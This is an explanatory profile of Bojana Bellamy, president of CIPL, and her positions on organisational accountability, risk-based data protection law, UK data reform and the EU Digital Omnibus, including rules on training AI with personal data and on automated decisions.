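# Bojana Bellamy's public positions on accountability, data protection and AI governance

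## Who is Bojana Bellamy, and what does Bellamy mean by accountability?

Bojana Bellamy is a data protection specialist and the president of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank that works on personal data and artificial intelligence policy. Bellamy argues that the law should hold organisations responsible for how well they protect people's data, but mostly let them choose how to do it. Bellamy calls this accountability, meaning that an organisation must put effective safeguards in place and be able to show that they work.

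Before CIPL, Bellamy spent eight years as a consultant at Privacy Laws & Business and then 12 years as global director of data privacy at the consulting company Accenture. CIPL's *Meet Bojana Bellamy* credits Bellamy with building a corporate privacy programme that covered more than 50 geographies. Some of this experience carries over into Bellamy's later arguments, in which the accountable organisation tends to resemble a large company with a well-staffed privacy office. Bellamy chaired the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the profession's membership body, in 2011–2012 and took over CIPL in September 2013. The UK government later chose Bellamy for its International Data Transfer Expert Council, as General Counsel News' *CIPL President Bojana Bellamy and Vivienne Artz OBE, Advisor to CIPL* reported. Some profiles still list that post as current, though Bellamy spoke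 of it in the past tense in April 2024.

### CIPL, its members and Hunton

A group of companies and the law firm now called Hunton founded CIPL in 2001. According to CIPL's membership page, members fund the work and the law firm (listed there as Hunton Andrews Kurth) subsidises it. The page gives a total of more than 75 member companies and project participants. These include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and TikTok, as well as Coca-Cola, Nike, Johnson & Johnson and Accenture, Bellamy's former employer.

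CIPL still appears to be Hunton Andrews Kurth's think tank, as Tech Policy Press' *Bojana Bellamy*, a contributor profile, describes it. CIPL's *Who We Are* mentions the law firm only as a co-founder and credits the support of member companies, which might suggest that the think tank has since become independent. But the 2026 copyright notice on CIPL's website places the organisation "at Hunton Andrews Kurth LLP", and the firm recruits CIPL members through its own site. The firm also benefits from the tie. When Bellamy won an IAPP award in 2019, Lisa Sotto, who heads Hunton's privacy practice, told the firm's blog that the award showed how CIPL "augments our firm's privacy practice".

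### Two hearings

Much of the public record of Bellamy's arguments in Bellamy's own words comes from two appearances before the UK Parliament. On 10 May 2023 Bellamy gave evidence by video to the House of Commons committee on the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (the DPDI Bill). The Bill proposed changing the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that took effect in May 2018 and that the UK kept after Brexit. The official record, Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting)* (2023), lists Bellamy on a half-hour panel with Eduardo Ustaran of the law firm Hogan Lovells and Vivienne Artz, who chaired a financial-sector committee on data. All three supported the Bill. The panel was less varied than it looked, since CIPL had described Artz as its external adviser when the government appointed Bellamy and Artz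 to the expert council. Civil-society witnesses gave evidence later that morning, and one of them, Tennison (2023), wrote in *DPDI Bill Committee Oral Evidence* that the day "starkly revealed the divergent views" on the Bill.

The second hearing, on 16 April 2024, was part of a House of Lords European Affairs Committee inquiry into adequacy, the European Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The transcript, *Data adequacy and its implications for UK-EU relations* (2024), is more useful for testing Bellamy's views because another witness, Zach Meyers of the think tank Centre for European Reform, disagreed with Bellamy about the GDPR's effect on innovation and the prospects of an alternative system for data transfers.

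### Compliance and accountability

In March 2026 Bellamy appeared on the *AI Governance Podcast*, produced by Enzai, which sells AI-governance software. The host's summary of the episode, *Compliance vs. accountability with Bojana Bellamy*, contrasts "tick-box" compliance with accountability that a company builds into its culture and its code. The wording is the host's, but Bellamy had made much the same distinction to MPs three years earlier. Bellamy told the committee that the DPDI Bill would not prescribe how organisations should protect people, "yet they are still accountable for the outcomes".

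CIPL's *What Good and Effective Data Privacy Accountability Looks Like* gives a more exact definition. An accountable organisation turns legal requirements into concrete, verifiable and enforceable controls, and can demonstrate internally and externally that those controls exist and are effective.

Suppose a retailer has a legal duty to delete customer records it no longer needs. A box-ticking retailer writes a deletion policy and files it. An accountable one makes a named manager responsible for deletion, runs a monthly job to remove old records, keeps the logs, and occasionally searches the database and backups to check that the records are gone, so it has evidence to show a regulator.

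This definition of accountability demands more of a company than box-ticking, and it need not mean deregulation. Bellamy holds both that organisations should have to prove that their safeguards work and that they, rather than the legislature, should choose those safeguards. A law could dictate the safeguards and still require proof that they work, so a good argument for requiring proof does not by itself show that organisations should get to choose.

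The demand for proof has wide support. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in its *Accountability Framework* that accountability "is not about ticking boxes" and tells organisations to review how effective their measures are as well as documenting them.

### The seven elements

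In 2018 CIPL published its accountability framework for data privacy programmes, which it draws as a wheel. IAPP's *The age of accountability* later reported Bellamy's view that accountability had become prominent, partly because of the pandemic. In October 2023 CIPL's *Ten Recommendations for Global AI Regulation* applied the same framework to AI and listed practices that companies already follow under each element. CIPL presents these practices as examples, not mandatory standards.

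- **Leadership and oversight.** Someone senior owns the programme. CIPL (2018) asks for support from middle and top management, and for staff such as a data protection officer who report to the board. For AI, a company might give one board member responsibility for it and set up a committee to review risky uses.
- **Risk assessment.** The organisation works out what harm a use of data could do, how likely it is and how serious, and weighs that against the benefits. It also reviews the privacy programme as a whole from time to time. One of the more demanding practices is to write down the trade-offs, for example where a more accurate system needs more personal data.
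- **Policies and procedures.** Internal rules turn the law and the risk assessment into instructions that staff can follow. They might require a pilot test before release, a check on suppliers, or encrypted data in some models.
- **Transparency.** The organisation explains what it does to the people affected, to regulators, to business partners and to its own staff, who need different explanations. It tells people when a machine made a decision, if they might be in doubt. It may also publish a "model card", a short document on how to use an AI model and how the developer evaluated it.
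- **Training and awareness.** Data scientists learn how to limit bias, and privacy staff train alongside engineers. CIPL also suggests teaching from cases in which a company halted a problematic AI system.
- **Monitoring and verification.** The organisation checks whether everything else works, through internal audits, tests of a model against past results, and human review of individual decisions that have legal effects.
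- **Response and enforcement.** People can complain and get a wrong decision put right, and the remedy comes from "a human, not a bot", to paraphrase CIPL's list.

Monitoring and response are the most important items on CIPL's list. A company can appoint an officer, fill in an assessment, publish a policy and run a training course without changing what happens to anyone's data. It finds out whether it has changed anything only when it tests its systems or listens to complaints. In most of the monitoring CIPL lists, the company checks itself, which is a problem discussed below.

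### A privacy notice, written two ways

Bellamy's clearest example, given in the last answer to the Lords committee, was the privacy notice, the document in which a company tells people what it does with their data. Bellamy wants the law to require that people understand and trust the company, rather than specify the points a notice must cover: "Do not tell people exactly how to write a privacy notice".

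If a fitness app records its users' heart rates, the GDPR requires a notice that identifies the company, the purposes and legal basis of the processing, who receives the data, how long the company keeps it and what rights users have, among other things. A lawyer can cover all this in a few thousand words, and a regulator can check it against the list in an hour, but hardly any user will read it. Bellamy suggested that if the company had to earn trust instead, it would try videos, plain explanations and answers to common questions. It would also tell people what it will *not* do with their data, which the law does not require. The fitness company might promise never to pass heart rates to insurers, and most users would probably care more about that than about the legal basis for processing.

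This is a convincing description of how people behave but a weaker argument for dropping the list. The GDPR allows the company to make the video as well, and it already requires notices to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, which is a demand for a result. Regulators, journalists and campaigners also use notices to find out who receives the data, and they need the dull items that a friendly video would leave out.

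Trust is also a difficult target, because it would be hard for a regulator to measure and a company can win it without deserving it. Shortly before Bellamy's answer, Baroness Nicholson had told the House of Lords European Affairs Committee that the public does not trust data systems "and quite rightly", given how often personal data leaks. If the distrust is justified, better explanations are the wrong remedy. Bellamy did pair trust with transparency in the same answer, and transparency is the safer legal standard, since a regulator could at least test whether users understand what the app does with their data.

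### The business case

Bellamy also tells companies that accountability is profitable. Bellamy applied this argument to AI on the 2026 podcast, discussing how boards should weigh the "loss of opportunity" in deploying AI as well as the risk of fines, according to Enzai's episode notes. A board that looks only at fines will treat its privacy office as a cost and will tend to refuse doubtful projects. If it also counts the products it never launched, it can see how a programme that separates safe projects from dangerous ones earns money.

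Bellamy told the Lords that a company that invests in privacy is more trusted, negotiates contracts more easily, has fewer breaches and deals with them faster. CIPL studied this with the technology company Cisco, which is a CIPL member. CIPL's *Leveraging Data Responsibly* (2024) summarises the January 2023 study, which reports a wide range of benefits for organisations that invest in privacy programmes. However, well-run companies may have both good privacy programmes and few breaches without one causing the other. Bellamy herself advised the Lords to take the surveys of the GDPR's costs and returns "with a pinch of salt".

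Another difficulty is that the lost opportunities a board counts are the company's own, while much of the harm from a bad decision falls on people outside it. Counting missed revenue will push a board to deploy more, but whether it also deploys more carefully depends on how honestly the company assesses risks. CIPL does not seem to think the business case is enough. In its 2023 paper, it asks governments to add incentives, such as lower penalties for companies that can demonstrate accountability.

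### Paperwork without protection

The most serious objection to this is that a company can have every part of a privacy programme and still protect nobody. The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman makes this case in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), which builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into American employers and civil rights law. Edelman found that employers responded to vague anti-discrimination statutes with policies, training and grievance procedures. Judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Waldman argues that the same is happening in privacy law. Because the law is open-ended, companies' privacy staff, lawyers and software suppliers decide in practice what it requires. They settle on assessments, training and audit trails, which can replace real protection.

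Bellamy and Waldman both dislike box-ticking, but Bellamy blames it on rules that are too detailed, while Waldman puts much of the blame on rules so loose that companies get to fill the gaps. If Waldman is right, a more flexible law would produce more empty paperwork, and CIPL's seven elements look like a list of the structures to worry about.

CIPL's definition requires an organisation to demonstrate that its controls are in place and effective, so a programme that exists only on paper does not count as accountability. That is fair, but it excludes such programmes only by definition and leaves open who checks the controls. CIPL recommends certification, audits and codes of conduct, and would reserve enforcement for repeated, serious and negligent breaches that cause real harm. Yet nearly six years after the GDPR took effect, Bellamy told the Lords that its provisions for certification and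 codes of conduct remained unrealised.

John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, told the Commons committee that a company may decide for itself whether it has a legitimate interest in using someone's data, but must be able to justify that decision if the ICO investigates. In the cases the ICO opens, accountability works as Bellamy intends.

In the session after Bellamy's, the MP Carol Monaghan asked what would happen with a less scrupulous company. Chris Combemale of the Data and Marketing Association partly conceded the point, but said that rogue traders generally ignore the law whatever it requires. His reply deals with rogue traders, but the symbolic-compliance argument is about the ordinary firm that keeps its records in order and settles each doubtful question in its own favour.

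In its 2023 paper, CIPL proposes that regulators be allowed to treat certified accountability as a mitigating factor when they set fines, and that accountable organisations get more freedom to develop AI. Regulators could then repeat the mistake of the judges Edelman studied, who gave credit for a structure without looking at its effects. The incentives could work if certifiers test results, for instance by trying to recover data that a company claims to have deleted. If certifiers only review documents, the scheme will reward companies for keeping good paperwork.

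The same disagreement arose in the debate on the DPDI Bill. Campaigners warned in written evidence, included in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* papers, that the Bill would "water down corporate accountability mechanisms". Bellamy told MPs that simpler impact assessments and records would bring better accountability in practice. A flexible record may well suit a company's risks better, but it is also harder for an outsider to compare with other companies' records. Neither side offered MPs a way to measure which effect would be larger.

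### Big Tech members and access to regulators

In 2021 Politico named Bellamy as a rulemaker on its first "Tech 28" list of people shaping technology in Europe and beyond. A press release from the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Centre for Information Policy Leadership President Bojana Bellamy Named to POLITICO’s Tech* (2021), reports that Politico cited Bellamy's access to the regulators who enforce the GDPR. Politico also wrote that CIPL's membership "reads like a Who's Who of tech influence", and named Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Huawei and Tencent. The two Chinese companies no longer appear on CIPL's membership list.

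Paying members of CIPL get access to policymakers and regulators. According to Hunton's recruitment page, *Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL)*, they can help shape responses to regulators' consultations and join delegation visits to policymakers and regulators. People also move between regulators and CIPL. In July 2025, CIPL's *Centre for Information Policy Leadership Announces Agreement with Stephen Almond to Join* (2025) reported that an ICO executive director would become its vice president of policy and consulting.

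So Bellamy speaks for an organisation whose funders would gain from rules that let them choose how to comply, and regulators hear its case more often than they hear most people's. This doesn't make the case wrong: the privacy-notice argument, for example, depends on whether people read notices, not on who funds the think tank. The funding matters more where CIPL's evidence comes from its own members, as in the Cisco study, and where harm falls on people who have no say in CIPL's work, as in Waldman's objection.

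## Why does Bellamy want data protection law to be less prescriptive?

Bellamy thinks that detailed rules go out of date quickly and make companies put effort into paperwork instead of preventing harm. A prescriptive rule sets out the steps an organisation must take, while an outcomes-based rule sets the result and leaves the method open. According to Hansard, Bellamy told MPs in 2023 that the GDPR "tells you how to do things", which does not help when technology moves faster than the rules. But she does not think the GDPR has failed, and much of her complaint is about how regulators have interpreted it.

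### The GDPR's record

In April 2024 Bellamy described the benefits and drawbacks of the GDPR's first six years to the House of Lords European Affairs Committee. Among the benefits, she said that boards now pay attention to privacy, and that large companies have built privacy programmes with trained staff and know better where their data is and who handles it. CIPL developed the argument a month later in *The GDPR's First Six Years* (2024), giving the example of product engineers, who once asked mainly which option was cheapest to build and now also ask whether it would be fair to customers. CIPL drew partly on replies from 24 companies, so this is to some extent their own account of how much they have improved.

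Bellamy said that regulators had neglected the GDPR's risk-based approach, under which duties and enforcement should follow the likelihood and seriousness of harm. She also accused European data protection authorities of treating data as bad in itself. The GDPR offers six legal grounds for using personal data, and in Bellamy's view the authorities have given too much weight to consent and too little to legitimate interests. The legitimate interests ground lets an organisation use data without consent if the person's rights do not outweigh its interest in doing so.

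The Dutch authority went furthest by holding that a purely commercial interest could never count as a legitimate interest. The European Commission wrote to the authority to object, according to CIPL's paper. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice also rejected such a narrow reading, which supports Bellamy on this point. The case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors, and the court still required such a use to be strictly necessary.

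CIPL gives good examples of consent working badly. If a fraud check needs consent, the fraudster can refuse it. If a private health insurer relies on consent, a customer can withdraw it and leave the insurer unable to run the policy. Almost everyone would agree that the processing should go ahead in these cases. Personalised advertising is a harder case, because the company gains from the processing and the person may well not want it. CIPL criticises a court ruling that requires consent for such advertising, and several of CIPL's largest members sell advertising.

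The codes of conduct and certifications that Bellamy called unrealised were meant to let companies prove good practice to outsiders. By CIPL's count, regulators had approved fewer than a handful of Europe-wide codes. CIPL asks industry to propose more codes and regulators to be more cooperative.

It is less clear how much of this the law itself causes. Bellamy told MPs that the GDPR is prescriptive. A year later CIPL described it as based on principles and risk, and only "somewhat prescriptive" in places, such as its rules on the records companies must keep and the form of their impact assessments. CIPL added that most of its recommendations needed no substantive change to the text. If cautious regulators are the main cause, a less prescriptive law might not help, because the same regulators would interpret it too.

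### How a risk-based rule works

A start-up with four employees might have an app that infers from people's phone use whether they are depressed, while a furniture wholesaler with 300 staff might hold only its customers' names, addresses and orders. A uniform rule would require both companies to fill in the same register and carry out the same assessment. A rule based on size would burden the wholesaler and exempt the start-up, although a leak from the start-up could lead to someone losing their job.

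Under a risk-based rule, each company first asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and how badly it would hurt someone. The start-up would have to test how often its app is wrong, limit who sees the results, encrypt them and perhaps drop some features. The wholesaler could manage with ordinary security and a short record. Bellamy told the Lords that small firms creating high risk are not exempt: "you have to do something to mitigate those risks, small or large". The trade association techUK thought that a local hairdresser, for example, should not face the same requirements as a company processing large amounts of complex data.

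Parts of the GDPR already work like this. For instance, the GDPR requires a full impact assessment only where processing is likely to create a high risk. Bellamy wants regulators to apply the same approach throughout, including when they choose which cases to pursue.

The main weakness of this approach is that the company itself first decides what counts as risky. Witnesses at the Commons hearing disagreed about the terms. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, suggested that Parliament give clearer criteria for "high risk", because the DPDI Bill would use the phrase to decide whether some duties applied. Chris Combemale of the Data and Marketing Association regarded marketing to loyal customers as low risk. Neil Ross of techUK said that his members, who work in many industries, found "low risk" confusing.

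CIPL's 2024 paper concedes that there is no consensus on what counts as a harm or how to measure its likelihood, and reports that regulators commonly complain that companies' risk assessments lack detail or do not exist. This is a problem for Bellamy's case, because a risk-based system can be only as good as those assessments. A uniform rule wastes the wholesaler's time, but it does not rely on the founders of the depression app to judge their own product.

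Complying with flexible rules also costs money. Bellamy told the Lords that technology companies may have up to 1,000 people building products to comply with data protection rules, which small firms cannot match. But companies with that many specialists are also best able to work out their own way of reaching an outcome. If a checklist is short, a small firm with no lawyer may prefer it to flexible rules.

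### What the GDPR costs

When Lord Jackson asked for evidence on costs, Bellamy said that Fortune 500 companies would spend a combined $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each. The IAPP and the accounting firm EY published that forecast in 2017, before the GDPR took effect, and it covered the Fortune Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue. Each had annual revenue of more than $20 billion, so $16 million was less than 0.1% of it. The figure supports Bellamy's remark that big companies can absorb the cost, but the forecast did not cover small ones.

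Bellamy also said that more than 80% of organisations spend over $1 million a year on compliance and 40% spend over $10 million. These shares closely match those in a 2017 PwC survey about the cost of preparing for the GDPR. If they come from that survey, they are not annual costs.

The 8% fall in profit that Bellamy attributed to a University of Oxford economist is better evidence. It matches a 2022 Oxford Martin School study by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, who compared companies by their exposure to the GDPR. The loss fell mainly on smaller companies, and the study found no significant effect on the largest technology firms. Lord Jackson had raised the same study, which he dated to March 2022, because it suggested that the law favoured big technology companies.

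Bellamy was cautious about all these surveys because companies do not employ economists to track what compliance costs them.

Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform replied that the UK had been under the GDPR for years and still produced more "unicorns", start-ups valued above $1 billion, than almost any country except China and the US. He thought the law helped by building trust and giving companies certainty. The comparison is at most suggestive, because other European countries had the same law and fewer unicorns, so much of Britain's success must have another cause, and nobody knows how many start-ups Britain would have had without the GDPR. The two witnesses also measured different things, since a law can cut the profits of ordinary small firms without stopping a few exceptional ones from growing. Meyers accepted that the GDPR has costs and wanted it to be clearer, especially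 for small companies.

### The DPDI Bill and the 2025 Act

The DPDI Bill was the UK's attempt to write some of this flexibility into law. Bellamy told MPs that in some respects it went beyond the GDPR, and gave the example of the "senior responsible individual", a senior manager who would answer for data protection. This person would have replaced the data protection officer, whom the GDPR protects from being told how to do the job or dismissed for doing it. A senior manager has more power to change what a company does, but the Bill would have given up some of the independence that lets a data protection officer object to a profitable project with less fear.

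Bellamy also praised a new right to complain directly to an organisation, which would have to respond. This could settle simple mistakes without involving the regulator. But Lawrence-Archer and Naik (2024), of the data rights agency AWO, warned that the Bill as a whole would make it easier for organisations to ignore people's requests and that disputes would take longer to resolve.

The three civil-society witnesses who spoke later that morning thought the Bill moved in the wrong direction. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, focused on access requests, which people use to find out what data an organisation holds about them. The Bill would have let organisations refuse requests that were "vexatious or excessive", and Bellamy said this merely clarified existing law. Tennison pointed to the government's own impact assessment, in which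 most of the savings for business came from refusing such requests. If that is right, the change was more than a clarification, because a rule that left the law unchanged would not produce those savings.

Tennison proposed that organisations publish their risk assessments for high-risk processing, so that fewer people would feel the need to ask. This would fit Bellamy's idea of accountability well, because both the public and the regulator could check the evidence, and companies could still choose their own safeguards.

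Bellamy wanted simpler impact assessments, but Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, wanted fuller ones. Thomas gave examples of workplaces where staff must hit a target rate to keep their jobs but do not know what the system counts. Time spent helping a customer, for instance, may not count. She argued that employers should assess such effects in advance, consult workers and look at equality as well as data protection. A light assessment can miss these effects, since an employer that considers only data security could rate the system as safe.

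Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said the law was too narrow in another way. Rules that apply only to identifiable people may not cover a system that reads people's faces or walks to sort them into groups without knowing who they are. He also said regulators would need more powers and capacity. That matters for Bellamy's approach because a regulator needs more expertise to judge an outcome than to check a form.

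The DPDI Bill never became law because it was still in the House of Lords when Parliament dissolved for the July 2024 election. The new government introduced its own bill, which kept only part of the earlier text and became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025.

| Proposal in the DPDI Bill | In the 2025 Act? |
|---|---|
| Senior responsible individual in place of the data protection officer | No |
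| Simpler impact assessments and records | No |
| Refusal of "vexatious or excessive" access requests | No, though organisations need make only a reasonable and proportionate search |
| Right to complain to the organisation | Yes, and it must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days |
| List of recognised legitimate interests, such as preventing crime | Yes |
| Research rules that cover commercial research | Yes |

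Parliament therefore kept several provisions that make particular uses of data easier and dropped those that would have given companies more choice in how they run their privacy programmes. Britain has not tested Bellamy's prediction that simpler assessments and records would improve accountability. Bellamy later joined officials from the ICO and the UK government on a panel billed as a discussion of whether the Act goes far enough (slides by Bellamy, Keaney and colleagues, *UK Data Reform in Focus*).

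### Should rights depend on risk?

Some critics object to the risk-based approach on principle, however well companies carry it out. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave have examined the tension in the GDPR between protecting fundamental rights and managing risk. If people have a right to know what a company holds about them, they have it whether the company holds their medical history or their shoe size. People do not have to show that they would otherwise come to harm before they can vote or get a fair trial. On this view, a regulator that ignores low-risk violations leaves some people without a right that the law guarantees them.

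The usual reply, which the EU's data protection authorities gave in 2014, is that people's rights hold whatever the level of risk, but duties such as record-keeping can be lighter where risk is low. Most of what Bellamy told Parliament is consistent with this view. The furniture wholesaler would keep fewer records, but its customers could still see and correct their data. According to a UK Parliament transcript, another witness in the Lords inquiry, like the critics, saw human rights as the correct basis for the law, but still thought the GDPR's rules "very complex and unrealistic".

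The reply works less well for sensitive data. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, sexuality and similar matters unless an exception applies. CIPL wants a risk-based approach here too, partly because the ban can hinder fraud checks and diversity programmes. But a ban protects people without anyone having to predict what will happen to their data, and such predictions can go badly wrong. A list of a congregation's members may look harmless until a hostile government wants it. Baroness Nicholson made a similar point when she reminded the Lords that Germany had learned about the misuse of citizens' data "the very hard way". When the possible harm is so severe and hard to foresee, a ban with exceptions seems the better default, and Parliament or the EU can add exceptions for fraud checks.

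### The Digital Omnibus

In 2024 CIPL mostly wanted regulators to reinterpret the GDPR, but by November 2025 it wanted lawmakers to amend it. On 17 November, CIPL announced 27 proposals in *Big Ideas for Simplification of Europe's Digital Rulebook* (2025), two days before the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, its own plan to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. In the full document, CIPL (2025) called for seven "surgical" updates to the GDPR and the EU's separate rules on electronic privacy, including an end to blanket cookie consent and a list of recognised legitimate interests, as in the UK. In the foreword she signed, Bellamy argues that Europe can both protect fundamental rights and have competitive digital services. After a Brussels roundtable the same month, CIPL (2026) wrote that "smarter" regulation does not require deregulation.

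The Commission's proposal overlaps with much of this. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, it would change the GDPR's rules on reusing data for new purposes, transparency and access requests, among others. The change to breach reporting illustrates the risk-based approach. Companies must now report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. CIPL complained in 2024 that this deadline makes companies report before they know whether they need to. According to the legal news site Lexgo, the Commission would require reports only for high-risk breaches and allow 96 hours. Regulators would receive fewer pointless reports, but they would be less likely to spot a company that has many small breaches.

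The most disputed change is to the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the records to a research company, which never gets the key. Under the Commission's proposal, the records would be personal data for the hospital but not for the research company if the company had no realistic means of identifying anyone. CIPL took a similar position in 2024, when it said that encrypted data should not count as personal when held by a third party without the keys. In June 2026 CIPL (2026) reported on a workshop that examined the drafting of this amendment and of the changes to the rules on sensitive data.

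The data protection authorities responded in February 2026 with a joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They broadly supported the aims of harmonising the rules and reducing the compliance burden, according to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes to European digital regulation* (2026). But they opposed the new definition. In Addleshaw Goddard's summary, they said it went further than the court rulings it was meant to reflect and might lead companies to look for loopholes.

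This objection is stronger than the complaint that the Omnibus is deregulation, and it should trouble a supporter of accountability. Most of Bellamy's proposals would change how a company protects personal data and shows that it has done so, but a narrower definition of personal data would change whether it has to do either. If the research company's records fall outside the GDPR, the company does not have to prove to the regulator under that law that its safeguards work, even if someone later finds a way to identify the patients.

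The authorities also differ from CIPL on access requests. The Commission would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the authorities welcomed a clearer rule but wanted it to depend on abusive intent. An employee who asks for her file because she is about to sue her employer has a purpose other than data protection, but she need not be acting in bad faith. CIPL's 2024 paper lists requests made to gather evidence for a lawsuit among its examples of "misuse".

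EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects to the package as a whole, arguing that it would replace a preventive law based on rights with one that relies on companies' discretion and self-assessment. In *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?*, the legal scholars De Gregorio and Ruschemeier also consider it legitimate to worry about diluting the EU's rights-based approach.

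The Omnibus is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) described as simplifying data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the new definition of personal data and would keep the GDPR's existing one, adding standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the Parliament.

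## What rules does Bellamy want for AI?

Bellamy wants companies to have more freedom to use personal data when they build and test AI systems, and people to have clear rights to challenge those systems' decisions. She starts from a conflict between privacy and fairness, which she discussed on the 2026 podcast, according to Enzai's summary. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. But to check its system for bias, a company may need data it would not otherwise collect.

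### Checking a lending model for bias

Suppose a bank tests a lending model on the records of 1,200 past borrowers who all repaid, so that every refusal is a mistake. The model refuses 160 of them, an error rate of about 13%, which the bank might accept. But if 1,000 of the borrowers belong to an ethnic majority and 200 to a minority, the model could have refused 100 of the majority and 60 of the minority, which would be error rates of 10% and 30%. The bank cannot discover this without knowing the borrowers' ethnicity. Hiding ethnicity from the model does not solve the problem, because postcodes and job histories can contain much the same information.

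Testing a hiring model is harder, because employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job. They still need the same data on protected groups.

The GDPR's ban on using sensitive data is a bigger obstacle here than its data minimisation rule. That rule allows data that is necessary for a purpose, and the bank can't run this test without ethnicity data. In its 2023 paper on AI regulation, CIPL argued that current laws may not give developers enough grounds to use data on "health, gender, and ethnicity" to counter bias. Gender is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a bank can already compare men with women without an exception. The gap is more serious in the EU than in the UK, where the law has an exception for monitoring equality between ethnic groups that could cover the bank's test.

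CIPL also asked for much broader changes. It suggested treating the training of an algorithm as a separate purpose, which would let developers collect more data at that stage. It also suggested letting companies reuse data for any purpose that does not conflict with the original one or increase the risk of harm. Yet some developers can evidently manage with less data, since the practices companies already use, according to Annex II of the same paper, include smaller but better datasets, synthetic data, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place.

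### Training as a legitimate interest

Bellamy told MPs in 2023 that she had hoped the DPDI Bill would "go a little further". She wanted it to include, as an example of a legitimate interest, using data to train algorithms so that they are "not discriminatory, not biased and function properly". Under the Bill, companies did not have to weigh interests on its "recognised" list against people's rights, but they did have to weigh those it gave only as examples, such as direct marketing. It is unclear which treatment Bellamy wanted, because she used the word "example" but also pointed to ministers' power to add to the provisions, which applied to the recognised list.

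One objection is that the proposal is too broad, because almost all training aims to make an algorithm "function properly", including training that has nothing to do with bias. Another is that a legitimate interest does not lift the ban on using sensitive data. The proposal would therefore help least with its strongest example, the bank, which would still need a separate exception to use ethnicity data.

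Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, worried that companies would treat legitimate interests as an excuse to do whatever they liked. According to Hansard, John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, replied that his office would ask whether the people who supplied the data could reasonably have expected its use. Someone who applied for a loan ten years ago probably did not expect their data to be used to train a model. Collins also asked about inferred data. A bank without ethnicity data might guess customers' ethnicity from their names and postcodes, and it could use the same guesses to test for fairness or to target advertising. Edwards said the existing law could deal with such cases, and that his office had fined a company for inferring people's health from their purchases.

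The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not include AI training in its list of recognised legitimate interests, so a British company that relies on legitimate interests to train AI must still weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses.

The European Commission went further in the Digital Omnibus. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI. The package would also relax the ban on using sensitive data to develop AI. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to correct bias, but only if other data would not suffice and they deleted the sensitive data afterwards. A new Article 4a would extend this permission to other systems.

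Lawyers and campaigners objected to different parts of this. CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bar associations, feared that the new Article 4a could weaken protection because it would refer only to the GDPR's "safeguards", where the existing text refers to its "provisions". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties worried that American and Chinese companies would misuse legitimate interests to train models with little oversight, as Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reported.

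A regional court in Cologne has also moved in the direction Bellamy favours. According to CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025), a report on AI systems that act with little supervision, the court ruled that legitimate interests can justify using large amounts of personal data to train AI. The court looked at whether Meta, a CIPL member, needed the dataset as a whole, and did not require it to justify each record. The ruling came in summary proceedings, so it did not settle the question for good.

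There is a good case for letting companies use sensitive data in bias tests, provided they use it for nothing else and delete it afterwards. That does not justify a general right to train on personal data, since most bias tests do not need one.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing them a loan. There are three exceptions:

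- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A decision that uses sensitive data also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

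Bellamy told MPs that the GDPR "sort of" prohibits AI by making automated decisions subject to consent or contract, which she called "really unrealistic". She left out decisions that a law authorises, an exception that matters to public bodies such as tax offices. The rule, Article 22, also doesn't stop a bank from using AI to advise an employee who makes the real decision. But she was right to call it a prohibition, as the EU's Court of Justice did in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. The court also held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

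Bellamy preferred the DPDI Bill's approach, which would give people the right to know that AI was involved in a decision, make representations, contest the decision and demand human review. For example, a woman whose bank refused her a loan would learn that a model had made the decision. She could explain that a missed payment on her record was the bank's own error and require an employee to review her case.

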